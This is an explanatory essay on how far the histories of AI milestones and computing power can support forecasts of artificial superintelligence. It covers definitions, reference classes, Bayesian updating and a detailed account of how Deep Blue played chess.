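# How far the histories of AI and computing can inform forecasts of artificial superintelligence

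## Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence: the terms and the historical record

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that would beat people at nearly everything, from physics to negotiation. Forecasters who try to estimate when ASI will arrive use two historical records, one of what AI systems achieved and when, and one of the growth of computing power. Most of the achievements in the first record belong to machines that did one thing, such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. This is the main reason to doubt that the first record can show when ASI will arrive.

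### Three kinds of system

Narrow AI means a system built or trained to perform well in one or a few domains. The usual example is the chess computer Deep Blue. A special-purpose algorithm on fast processors turned out to be enough for chess, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such a program "plays chess; it can do no other". He also recalls a view from the late 1950s that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

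A system's breadth is separate from its skill. In *Superintelligent*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky grades a machine's performance in a single domain from subhuman through par-human and two grades of superhuman to optimal, where no better performance is possible. A program that never loses at tic-tac-toe is optimal in that domain, even if it can do nothing else. Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as a system that is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in all cognitive domains.

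General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that performs at about human level across most cognitive domains. Writers differ over which humans and which tasks to use for the comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly from Google DeepMind, uses the median person on most cognitive tasks as its standard. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, points out that this wording leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most".

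A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) explains that such definitions must specify a broad range of domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, such as arithmetic and chess. Otherwise, a pocket calculator would count as a superintelligence.

The harder choice in defining superintelligence is whom the machine has to beat. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. This definition compares the machine with individuals. The paper does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do badly at many things a single person does easily,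 such as holding a conversation in real time.

Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that reliably outperforms an organization of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without that limit, the human standard would keep rising, and people could in principle match any ASI by first building one and giving it the problem.

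A machine clearly better than any individual physicist, novelist or diplomat at their own work would satisfy Bostrom's 1998 wording. It could still be much less capable than an entire research field, so a forecaster who uses the stricter definition should give a later date. How much later is hard to say, because Genewein and colleagues also allow millions of copies of an AI to count as one system. If copies can cooperate well, going from beating the best expert to beating the whole field might mostly require buying more computers.

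AI researchers' forecasts can change greatly with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the survey asked about "full automation of labor", the median date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues read the second question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which explains some of the 69-year gap but hardly all of it, since jobs consist of tasks. In their view, prediction markets have the opposite bias. A market needs a criterion that somebody can check, and such a criterion is narrower and therefore easier to meet early.

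### Milestones from the 1950s to 2026

A milestone is a dated event in which an AI system first reaches a stated level of performance at a stated task. The list of milestones begins around the summer of 1956, when AI became a field of research at a workshop at Dartmouth College. Most of the early entries come from Bostrom, and the achievements of 2026 come from Genewein and colleagues.

| Year | System | What it did | Range |
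|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Arthur Samuel's checkers program | Used machine learning; Samuel's program became the first to learn to play a game better than its creator | One game |
| 1956 | Logic Theorist | Proved most of the theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica* | Formal logic |
| 1979 | BKG | Beat the backgammon world champion in an exhibition match, with lucky dice | One game |
| 1992 | TD-Gammon | Reached championship level at backgammon by playing against itself | One game |
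| 1994 | Chinook | Won an official world championship in checkers, a first for a program in any game of skill | One game |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat the world chess champion | One game |
| 2011 | Watson | Beat the two best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Trivia questions |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Set a new standard at recognizing objects in photographs | Image recognition |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional, at Go | One game |
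| 2021 | AlphaFold | Predicted the structures of proteins | One scientific problem |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Scored well on exams in law, mathematics and biology | Many subjects |
| 2026 | General-purpose models from several companies | Proved open conjectures; moved a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks | Many domains |

For almost seventy years, each new entry in the list is a different system built for a different task. Little of Chinook, for example, was useful in building Watson. The last two rows describe single models that handle many subjects, so the part of the list that most resembles superintelligence covers only a few years.

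The list also has no common unit of progress. Nobody can say how far chess is from checkers, or whether predicting protein structure is more advanced than playing Go, so a forecaster cannot extrapolate a trend from the entries. The list omits failures too. Funding and interest collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods known as AI winters, after methods that had worked in small demonstrations proved hard to extend to bigger problems. The standard for inclusion also changes over time. John McCarthy, who organized the Dartmouth workshop, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore".

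### Computing power, algorithms and benchmarks

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training is the stage at which a system learns from data, and for the largest models it takes far more compute than answering any one question afterwards. Computing power has a common unit, so an engineer can plot machines from 1960, 1997 and 2026 on the same chart. Bostrom noted at the time that the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second.

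The chart measures calculation, though, and calculation turns into ability only through an algorithm. In an example from Bostrom's book, an early theorem-proving program looks for a proof by trying every sequence of lines, with five possibilities for each line. A five-line proof means checking 3,125 sequences, which is trivial, but a fifty-line proof means checking about 9 × 10^34. No plausible growth in hardware would have made that search feasible. Progress needed programs that exploit the structure of the problem to skip nearly all of the sequences.

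Algorithmic progress, that second source of improvement, is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a system to the level of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system often used as a reference point, has since fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a job that takes a machine 900 hours would take 300 hours a year later and 100 the year after that. Forecasters often multiply the two sources and call the product effective compute. If a laboratory doubles its hardware in a year when algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold.

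Researchers use benchmarks to measure how much any of this improves a system's abilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare two systems on it. One example is ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that AlexNet became known for classifying. Benchmarks supply the numbers that the list of milestones lacks, but each covers only the tasks its designers included. They also become saturated, which means that models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer distinguish between them. Leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues.

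Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example of how saturation makes a measurement less precise. METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit where Cotra works, rates software tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them. Early in 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take an expert 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test suite had too few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

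### Where AI stands in December 2026

Unlike Deep Blue, today's leading systems are general-purpose models. Each can write software, work on mathematics and discuss the law in ordinary language, and they often run as agents that carry out long jobs on their own. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results from 2026 includes a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum computers. AI also found, checked and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests, which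 fit that description. Models are still improving fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they lag on work that calls for judgment. Models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Current models are therefore too broad to count as narrow AI, but their abilities are too uneven to meet the DeepMind definition of AGI.

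### Four questions a forecast may answer

A forecast of superintelligence can be about whether such a system is possible, when it will arrive, how quickly AI will progress from human level to superintelligence, or what warning people will have. Evidence that is useful for one of these questions may be nearly useless for another.

Milestones most directly show what machines can do. In the field's first decades, sceptics often claimed that no machine could ever do some particular thing, and researchers responded by building a small program that did it. Each success refuted only that one claim, so a long run of victories at board games added rather little to the case for a machine that is better than humans at everything. Failures are weak evidence that AI is impossible. Early researchers set dates that passed without result, but as Bostrom observes, this shows only that the problem was harder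 than they thought.

Timing is harder to forecast because it requires both a rate of progress and a defined endpoint, and the definitions above show how much the endpoint can vary. The forecast date can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the day a capability first exists, probably inside the company that made it, the day it is in wide use, and the day it visibly changes the economy. With earlier technologies, these events could be far apart. In American factories, productivity gains from electric power came two to four decades after adoption began. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, however, so the intervals seen with earlier technologies may not apply to AI.

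In surveys that Bostrom collected for his 2014 book, respondents gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance that it would do so within thirty. A subgroup of leading researchers gave lower chances, 5% and 50%. Bostrom thought a fast transition was more likely than the respondents did. These are all opinions about an event with no precedent, and someone could be confident that superintelligence will arrive this century without knowing which of them to believe.

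Warning requires a sign that appears early enough to act on and that people outside the laboratories can see. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI doing more than half of the work of AI research. Companies hold most of the evidence on the second. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

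METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The most bullish of these forecasters had previously given even odds that an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff would exist before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

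## When a past case supports a forecast about a new one

No superintelligence has arrived yet, so forecasts of when one will must rely on evidence from other things, such as a chess computer, a set of software benchmarks or the Industrial Revolution. Philosophers of science have proposed fairly specific conditions for when such reasoning works. Most of their examples come from physics and medicine, but the conditions apply to AI with little difficulty.

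### Arguments from analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form of an argument by analogy. If one thing (the source) resembles another (the target) in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, then the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one. In 1934, for instance, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine and saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did.

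The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants. Like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. His argument has the same form as Schaumann's but is much weaker.

Counting similarities does not show how strongly a past case supports a forecast, though John Stuart Mill thought it could. He reasoned that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they agree in any other. But properties do not come in countable units. It is unclear, for example, whether being lit by the sun is a separate similarity from orbiting it. The person making the argument also chooses which properties to list. Some similarities deserve no weight at all. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with",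 applied to line segments. Swans of one color tend to live in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

Mary Hesse, writing in 1966, separated two sets of relations. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the source and the target. Vertical relations hold within each of them and connect one feature to another, as a cause connects to its effect. Reid's list is entirely horizontal. It supports the conclusion only if moons and rotation have something to do with why there is life on Earth. Hesse set three conditions for a good analogy in science:

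- The source and the target share observable properties.
- In the source, a causal link connects the shared properties to the feature being predicted.
- The target is not known to lack anything essential to that link.

For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. According to Hesse, they had to give up the analogy when they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

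These conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they do laboratory electricity. He knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods. In his 2010 account, Paul Bartha therefore allows other connections, such as a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. He requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the predicted one, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target.

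Both accounts imply that an extra similarity can weaken an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars is much colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, and in that respect more like Antarctica. But the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold makes life less likely.

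Suppose someone expects superintelligence to come with decades of warning because chess computers did. Deep Blue and a superintelligence would both run on digital chips, have human designers, and beat the best people at something, but only some of these similarities are relevant to the warning. Beating the best people, for example, has little to do with it. Chess programs improved gradually because faster processors let them look further ahead, which made them play better. The analogy gives the forecast some support if added computing power improves general ability in a similarly steady way.

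### Reference classes

A forecaster's set of past cases is called a reference class, and the share of them with a given outcome is the base rate. If 40 of 50 comparable rail projects finished late, the base rate of lateness is 80%, which is a sensible first estimate of the chance that the next one will be late.

It is hard to decide which past cases are comparable to a new one. The next rail project may also be a tunnel, a public contract and the builder's first job abroad, and the base rate may differ in each of those classes. This is the reference class problem. One can classify an event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification (Hájek, *The reference class problem is your problem too*, 2007). Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of this problem, including the one that treats probability as a personal degree of belief,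 though philosophers usually treat it as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. A forecaster who says that a 10% chance of superintelligence is only an opinion therefore still faces the problem.

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that estimating many probabilities at once, rather than just one, reduces the reference class problem, and that purely statistical tools can then keep it small. The same tools cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers is therefore in a much better position than someone forecasting a single event, the arrival of the first superintelligence.

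### The dispute over the outside view

Taking the outside view means forecasting from a reference class and setting aside the particulars of the case, while taking the inside view means reasoning from those particulars. The outside view has good experimental support in everyday planning. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They also said they had finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past, so their past experience would have given a better forecast than their plans did.

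*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) discusses a forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who noticed that transistor counts, disk sizes, network capacity and pixels per dollar all grow exponentially. Kurzweil put AI in the same category and inferred that it would grow exponentially too. The data on transistors and disks are good, but putting AI in the same category is the weak step in the argument.

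The best-known dispute is between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. It goes back at least to 1998, when Hanson asked Yudkowsky in a message, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, which past growth processes could serve as analogies for explosive growth. The candidates included the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals and scientific progress. By 2008 Hanson had settled on his own class of cases, the rare occasions when something began to grow much faster than before.

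| Era | Approximate start | What doubled | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | Brain size | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | Population | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | Population | 860 years |
| Industry | 1730 | The economy | 58 years at first, now about 15 |

From these figures Hanson projected that the next era would have a doubling time of one or two weeks. The table has only three jumps, and the quantity that doubles changes from brain size to population to economic output. The result also depends on how one fits the numbers. Growth became roughly 150 times faster at one jump, 270 times at another and 57 times at the last, using industry's present doubling time of fifteen years. Dividing fifteen years by the largest and smallest of these factors gives a range of three weeks to three months. Hanson acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum's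 *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that knowledge of these transitions becomes more speculative the further back one looks.

A blogger who wrote as "taw" put the idea of an AI-driven singularity in the reference class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, replied that one could just as well group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the origin of human design, which would suggest that anyone who expects things to go on as before will look absurdly cautious. Yudkowsky called the exchange "reference class tennis". Choosing a class before the event amounts to making the forecast, and the right class will be clear only afterward.

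Yudkowsky also explained why the outside view works for predicting when students will finish their homework. A new essay is about as similar to past essays as they are to one another, and much the same forces determine when each one gets done. Agriculture, industry and self-improving AI don't have this similarity or these shared causes, so the method's success with students is no reason to trust it here.

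Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the argument with a single projection, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He thought the important question was how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are. Outside views use surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views use longer chains of inference through concepts with less of a track record, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". His point is fair, as Yudkowsky's alternative shows. Yudkowsky preferred causal reasoning that yields "weak, vague predictions", such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. Such a prediction may well be right, but nobody can score it because it has no date.

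Yudkowsky's barrel test still seems right, and Hanson's later forecasts show the danger of ignoring it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because the current AI boom looked no different from earlier ones on an outside view. The earlier booms ended in AI winters, but this one went on to produce general-purpose models that prove open conjectures. It resembled its predecessors in excitement and investment, which turned out to be poor indicators of what the technology could do.

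*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that base rates about what one person can achieve stop applying once a model can draft an academic paper in an afternoon, because AI is changing the population they came from. The term "outside view" has also become vague, and people now use it when they extend a trend, defer to experts or simply find a prediction too strange to believe. Some of these are reasonable, but the studies of students and their essays are not evidence for any of them.

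### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

The main argument against learning much about superintelligence from history can be put in three premises:

1. The record of AI consists mainly of narrow systems.
2. Superintelligence differs from narrow systems in ways that affect when it arrives and how fast it develops.
3. A past case supports a forecast only if it is like the new case in the ways that affect the outcome.

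The record would then support few forecasts about the timing and speed of superintelligence. Whether it is possible at all is a separate question.

The premise about narrow systems was plainly true when Deep Blue and AlphaGo were the leading examples. The best objection now is that counting milestones gives too much weight to old ones. Since 2023 single models have worked across many subjects, and researchers have measured them far more often than anyone measured chess computers. The history of computing power also covers more than narrow systems, because the same chips can run a chess program or a language model. Whether the premise still holds depends on how many measurements of general systems exist and how many years they span. There are now many measurements, but they span only a few years. That is enough to estimate a recent rate of progress but gives little evidence of how such a trend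 behaves over decades.

The premise about relevant differences rests partly on the breadth of advanced AI and partly on the prospect that it could do AI research, which no chess computer could do. An opponent can reply that the process of improvement is the same in both cases. Hanson told AI Impacts that innovation mostly consists of many small advances with an occasional bigger one, and that no academic field is "lumpy" when one measures progress by citations. If general ability also accumulates from thousands of small improvements, forecasters may be able to learn something about general systems from the rate of progress in narrow ones. They could test this by comparing rates of improvement in the two kinds of system and looking for any change once AI does part of the research. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate is early evidence of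 such a change, and it favors the sceptic's premise. But if the relevant difference speeds up progress, forecasts based on the old record will tend to be too late, so the sceptic's argument would not show that superintelligence is far off.

The premise about likeness is close to what Hesse required, and it is open to the same reply, that people often predict well without knowing what affects the outcome, as Franklin did. Armstrong and Sotala describe Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a highly successful model that includes no causes. There is also an example from AI in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), which reports that the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov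 in 1997.

This is a good objection to the strict wording of the premise, but it does not help much with superintelligence. Russell and Norvig's line and Kasparov's rating were on the same scale, so they could see where the two would meet. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that no metric exists for progress toward general machine intelligence, which is what most AI forecasts have been about. Without one, a forecaster has to assume that something measurable, such as computing power or the length of software tasks, stands in for general ability. Forecasters can test that assumption by making forecasts from the stand-in and scoring them later.

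Another reply to the likeness premise is that the past case can be a group of forecasters instead of a machine. If people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, their errors are a record of how such forecasts go wrong, and today's forecasters resemble those earlier ones more than today's models resemble Deep Blue.

### Missing data, grind and insight

Risk analysts face the same difficulty when they build quantitative models, which need a number for every input. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) shows how to model artificial superintelligence with a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an outcome to the combinations of events that could produce it. In the paper's simple version, a catastrophe requires that superintelligence is physically possible, that somebody builds it, that it gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and that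 its actions are unsafe. People might build it directly or build a lesser "seed" AI that designs its own successors.

Each of these boxes needs a probability. For nuclear plants or aircraft, analysts can get many of the numbers from failure records. But Barrett and Baum write that because superintelligence is unprecedented, there will be "no empirical data for large portions of the parameters". They had already drawn a more detailed tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), where they treated every event as either true or false because so many of the probabilities were highly uncertain.

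When an analyst has no estimate for one step in a forecast, one option is to spread the probability evenly over a range of years. Suppose that superintelligence needs a breakthrough, and that the analyst gives each year from 2015 to 2100 the same chance of producing it. That is about 1.2% a year, or 14% for 2015 to 2026. Extending the range to 2200 lowers the figure for the same twelve years to about 6.5%, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Barrett and Baum mention this sensitivity as a reason to be careful with even distributions.

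They recommend expert judgment instead, with precautions. People who study superintelligence should help decide which steps belong in the model, while specialists in technological forecasting should estimate how long those steps usually take. The model should also include intermediate steps that people can check as they happen. Even so, experts disagree, and Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, found that allowing for their differences can greatly change the estimated risk of catastrophe.

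Expert judgment does not really avoid the sceptical argument. An expert with no data on superintelligence is presumably relying on theory or on a comparison with the past, and that comparison has to meet the same conditions as any other. An analyst who asks experts for their reasons as well as their numbers may at least learn which comparison they used.

History helps more with some boxes than with others. Barrett and Baum borrow Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is gradual progress from repeatedly applying established techniques. Their examples are chip manufacturing, which keeps lowering the cost of computation, and brain imaging, which might one day be detailed enough for a computer to emulate a brain. Insight is an intellectual breakthrough that brings fast, transformative progress, such as an algorithm for superintelligence that needs no advanced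 hardware.

A forecaster can extrapolate progress that comes from grind, because past measurements show the rate and the work continues as long as enough people are doing it. This doesn't work for insight, because the dates of earlier breakthroughs do not show how many more superintelligence requires, or whether any of them is close. This is why Barrett and Baum's diagram for insight has a separate branch, with its own probability, for every year to 2100.

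Progress that depends on new ideas can still follow a steady trend. Algorithmic progress consists of ideas, yet the compute needed to match an older system such as AlexNet has fallen year after year. A forecaster can extrapolate the combined effect of many small insights without being able to predict any one of them. Much of the disagreement about when superintelligence will arrive is therefore about what kind of work remains. Past trends are useful to forecasters who think larger models and many modest improvements will be enough, but of very little use to those who think an essential idea is missing, though both may agree on every measurement to date.

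### How far one milestone should move a forecast

Bayes' theorem gives a way to put numbers on all this. In its simplest form it uses odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that superintelligence is near, say within ten years, so the odds are 1 to 9. Then a milestone occurs that is 1.1 times as likely if superintelligence is near as if it is not. The odds become 1.1 to 9, or a probability of about 11%. If the milestone were five times as likely, the odds would become 5 to 9, or about 36%.

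Reaching a milestone in a narrow domain is usually weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. Russell and Norvig could predict the date of the chess victory from chess ratings alone, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2005 and someone who expected it in 2200 could both have accepted their trend line. If the first put the chance of a computer champion by 1997 at 88% and the second at 80%, the victory favors the earlier date by a ratio of only 1.1. A failure would have been more informative, because the chances of no computer champion are then 12% and 20%, a ratio of 0.6. A forecaster who had given the earlier date a 10% chance would have lowered it to about 6%.

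Small updates can add up, but only if they are independent. About seventeen independent milestones, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would have the same effect as one with a ratio of five. Victories at checkers, chess and Go are not independent, because faster computers contributed to all of them. After the first few, another victory is mostly evidence that computers are still getting faster.

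Evidence that is five times as likely if superintelligence is near as if it is far away must be rare in the second case. Reasonable candidates would be a single model that became expert in many fields without being redesigned for each, or AI that did most of the work of AI research. Even then, the ratio of five would be a judgment, because nobody has a sample of worlds in which superintelligence was near. The forecaster has to estimate both probabilities from some theory of how general ability develops.

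The ratio can also change as people learn how a machine works. In the late 1950s, some people would have seen a computer chess champion as very strong evidence that general AI was near. It stopped looking that way once people learned that a special-purpose program could become champion.

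## Deep Blue: how it played and what its victory showed

Feng-hsiung Hsu began building a chess machine in 1985, as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and later continued the work at IBM. Deep Blue, the resulting machine, first played a match against Garry Kasparov in February 1996. It won the opening game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion at normal tournament speed, but lost the match 4–2. IBM then doubled its speed, and it won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

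Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), the engineers who built Deep Blue, attribute its victory to several features of the design. They put a chess search engine on a single chip, ran hundreds of these chips in parallel, and searched some lines of play more deeply than others. They also gave the machine a complex method of scoring positions and a database of grandmaster games. How much a forecaster can learn about general AI from the victory depends largely on how many of these features would work outside chess.

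### The parts of the machine

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own answers to those, forming a game tree. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops after some number of turns and scores each position, with higher scores for positions that favor it. It then works backward from these scores, picking the move with the highest score at its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the one with the lowest.

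Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer while examining fewer positions. Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score for the program |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 3 |
| A | A2 | 5 |
| B | B1 | 2 |
| B | B2 | Not needed |

The opponent would answer A with A1, so A is worth 3. After B, the opponent can limit the program to 2 by playing B1, and would choose B2 only if it were worse for the program. B is therefore worth at most 2, and the program can reject it without looking at B2.

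Pruning saves one position in four here, but the saving grows quickly with depth. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) gives an average of 38 legal moves per turn. To look twelve turns ahead, six for each player, a program without pruning would have to score 38^12 positions, or about 9 × 10^18. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed roughly 1,400 years. With pruning, and with the best move always examined first, the number falls to about 2 × 38^6, or 6 billion positions, which Deep Blue could examine in 30 seconds. No program orders its moves perfectly, so the real saving is smaller, but Deep Blue had an average of three minutes per move. It typically looked ahead six to eight moves by each player, and twenty or more in some positions.

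Alpha-beta search works for chess and for other games, such as checkers, in which two players take turns, see the whole position and want opposite results. It offers little to someone running a company, because customers and suppliers are not trying to produce the worst outcome for the firm, and nobody can list all the moves open to them.

Deep Blue had 480 special chess chips, sixteen for each of its 30 ordinary processors. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, writes that they provided most of the machine's computing power. On each chip, an eight-by-eight grid of circuits, laid out like a chessboard, generated the legal moves, while other sections scored positions and controlled the search. The chips would have been useless for weather forecasting, or even for checkers. Without them, Deep Blue was a fairly ordinary supercomputer, the 259th most powerful in the world.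 It performed about 11 billion arithmetic operations a second, less than a hundredth of what the fastest machine managed that year.

Deep Blue's scoring method, called the evaluation function, had about 8,000 parts, many of them for special kinds of position. It weighed such things as the king's safety against control of space. The team set the weights by analyzing thousands of master games, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped adjust the rules before the rematch.

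Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge as well as fast search, although accounts often say it won by "brute force". Hsu recalls that the team emphasized speed at first, and that he wanted to see what would happen if a chess machine like Belle, a leading special-purpose machine of the early 1980s, ran a thousand times faster. When the engineers designed the final chips, they treated speed as secondary. They tried to include every consideration found in chess books, and added terms to correct the known weaknesses of computer players. Almost none of this knowledge applies outside chess, but the team's practice of fitting numerical weights to examples of expert play, a basic form of machine learning, does.

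Deep Blue had an opening book of about 4,000 positions and a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. It also had endgame databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces and many with six. Engineers can build such a database by working backward from checkmate, so that the program can look up the result instead of calculating it. Stored answers like these help only when exactly the same situation comes up again, which may not happen even in chess. The team prepared Deep Blue especially for the openings it expected from Kasparov, but none of that preparation came up in the rematch, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019).

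In *AI as Sport*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1997) used an imaginary board, eight squares by thirty-two, to test how much Deep Blue's design depended on ordinary chess. He thought people would play almost as well on it, because they divide a position into regions, consider each somewhat separately, and then look at how the regions interact. Programs like Deep Blue treat the position as a whole, so they would have far too many moves to consider. If the wide board offered four times as many moves per turn, the positions Deep Blue could examine in three minutes would cover only eight turns instead of twelve, even with perfect pruning. The actual Deep Blue could not have played the new game at all, because its chips had an eight-by-eight board built in.

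### The properties of chess behind the design

Chess suited this approach in four ways that most human work does not.

| Property of chess | How Deep Blue's designers used it | Running a company | Running a research program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | They built the legal moves into the chips | Laws and competitors change, and managers can invent new options | Researchers invent new instruments and may change the question |
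| Full information | The program always had the complete position | Rivals' plans and customers' wishes are partly hidden | The unknown facts are the reason for the work |
| A clear winner | They could judge every choice by its effect on winning | Higher profit this year may mean lower profit later | The value of a result may stay unclear for decades |
| A perfect simulator | The program could try billions of moves before playing one | Trying a new price takes months, and nobody can fully undo it | Experiments cost time and money, and some fail for unrelated reasons |

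The philosopher John Searle dismissed Deep Blue because of the second property. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report on the 1996 match, he called chess mathematically "a trivial game because there's perfect information about it". He argued that every position has a best move, so a machine that finds it better than people do matters no more than a calculator that adds better than they do. But full information alone does not make a problem easy, as the 1,400-year search suggests.

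The simulator was probably more important. A program can use the rules of chess to work out exactly where any sequence of moves would lead, with very little computation. A company's computer model of its market will contain mistakes, and a program that searches the model for the most profitable plan will tend to find plans that look profitable only because of those mistakes. More computing power makes the search more thorough without correcting the model.

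AI models in 2026 can work in many more domains than Deep Blue could, but it still matters whether a task has a clear result. METR found that models were improving fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

### Why researchers expected more from chess

In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess. According to Ensmenger, Shannon chose chess partly because its moves and goal were "sharply defined", and because it was neither trivial nor too hard. Shannon also pointed out that people generally think chess requires thinking. A machine that played well would therefore force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their definition of thinking, as many did after 1997.

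In November 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. It also predicted that, within the same ten years, a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction came true after almost forty years.

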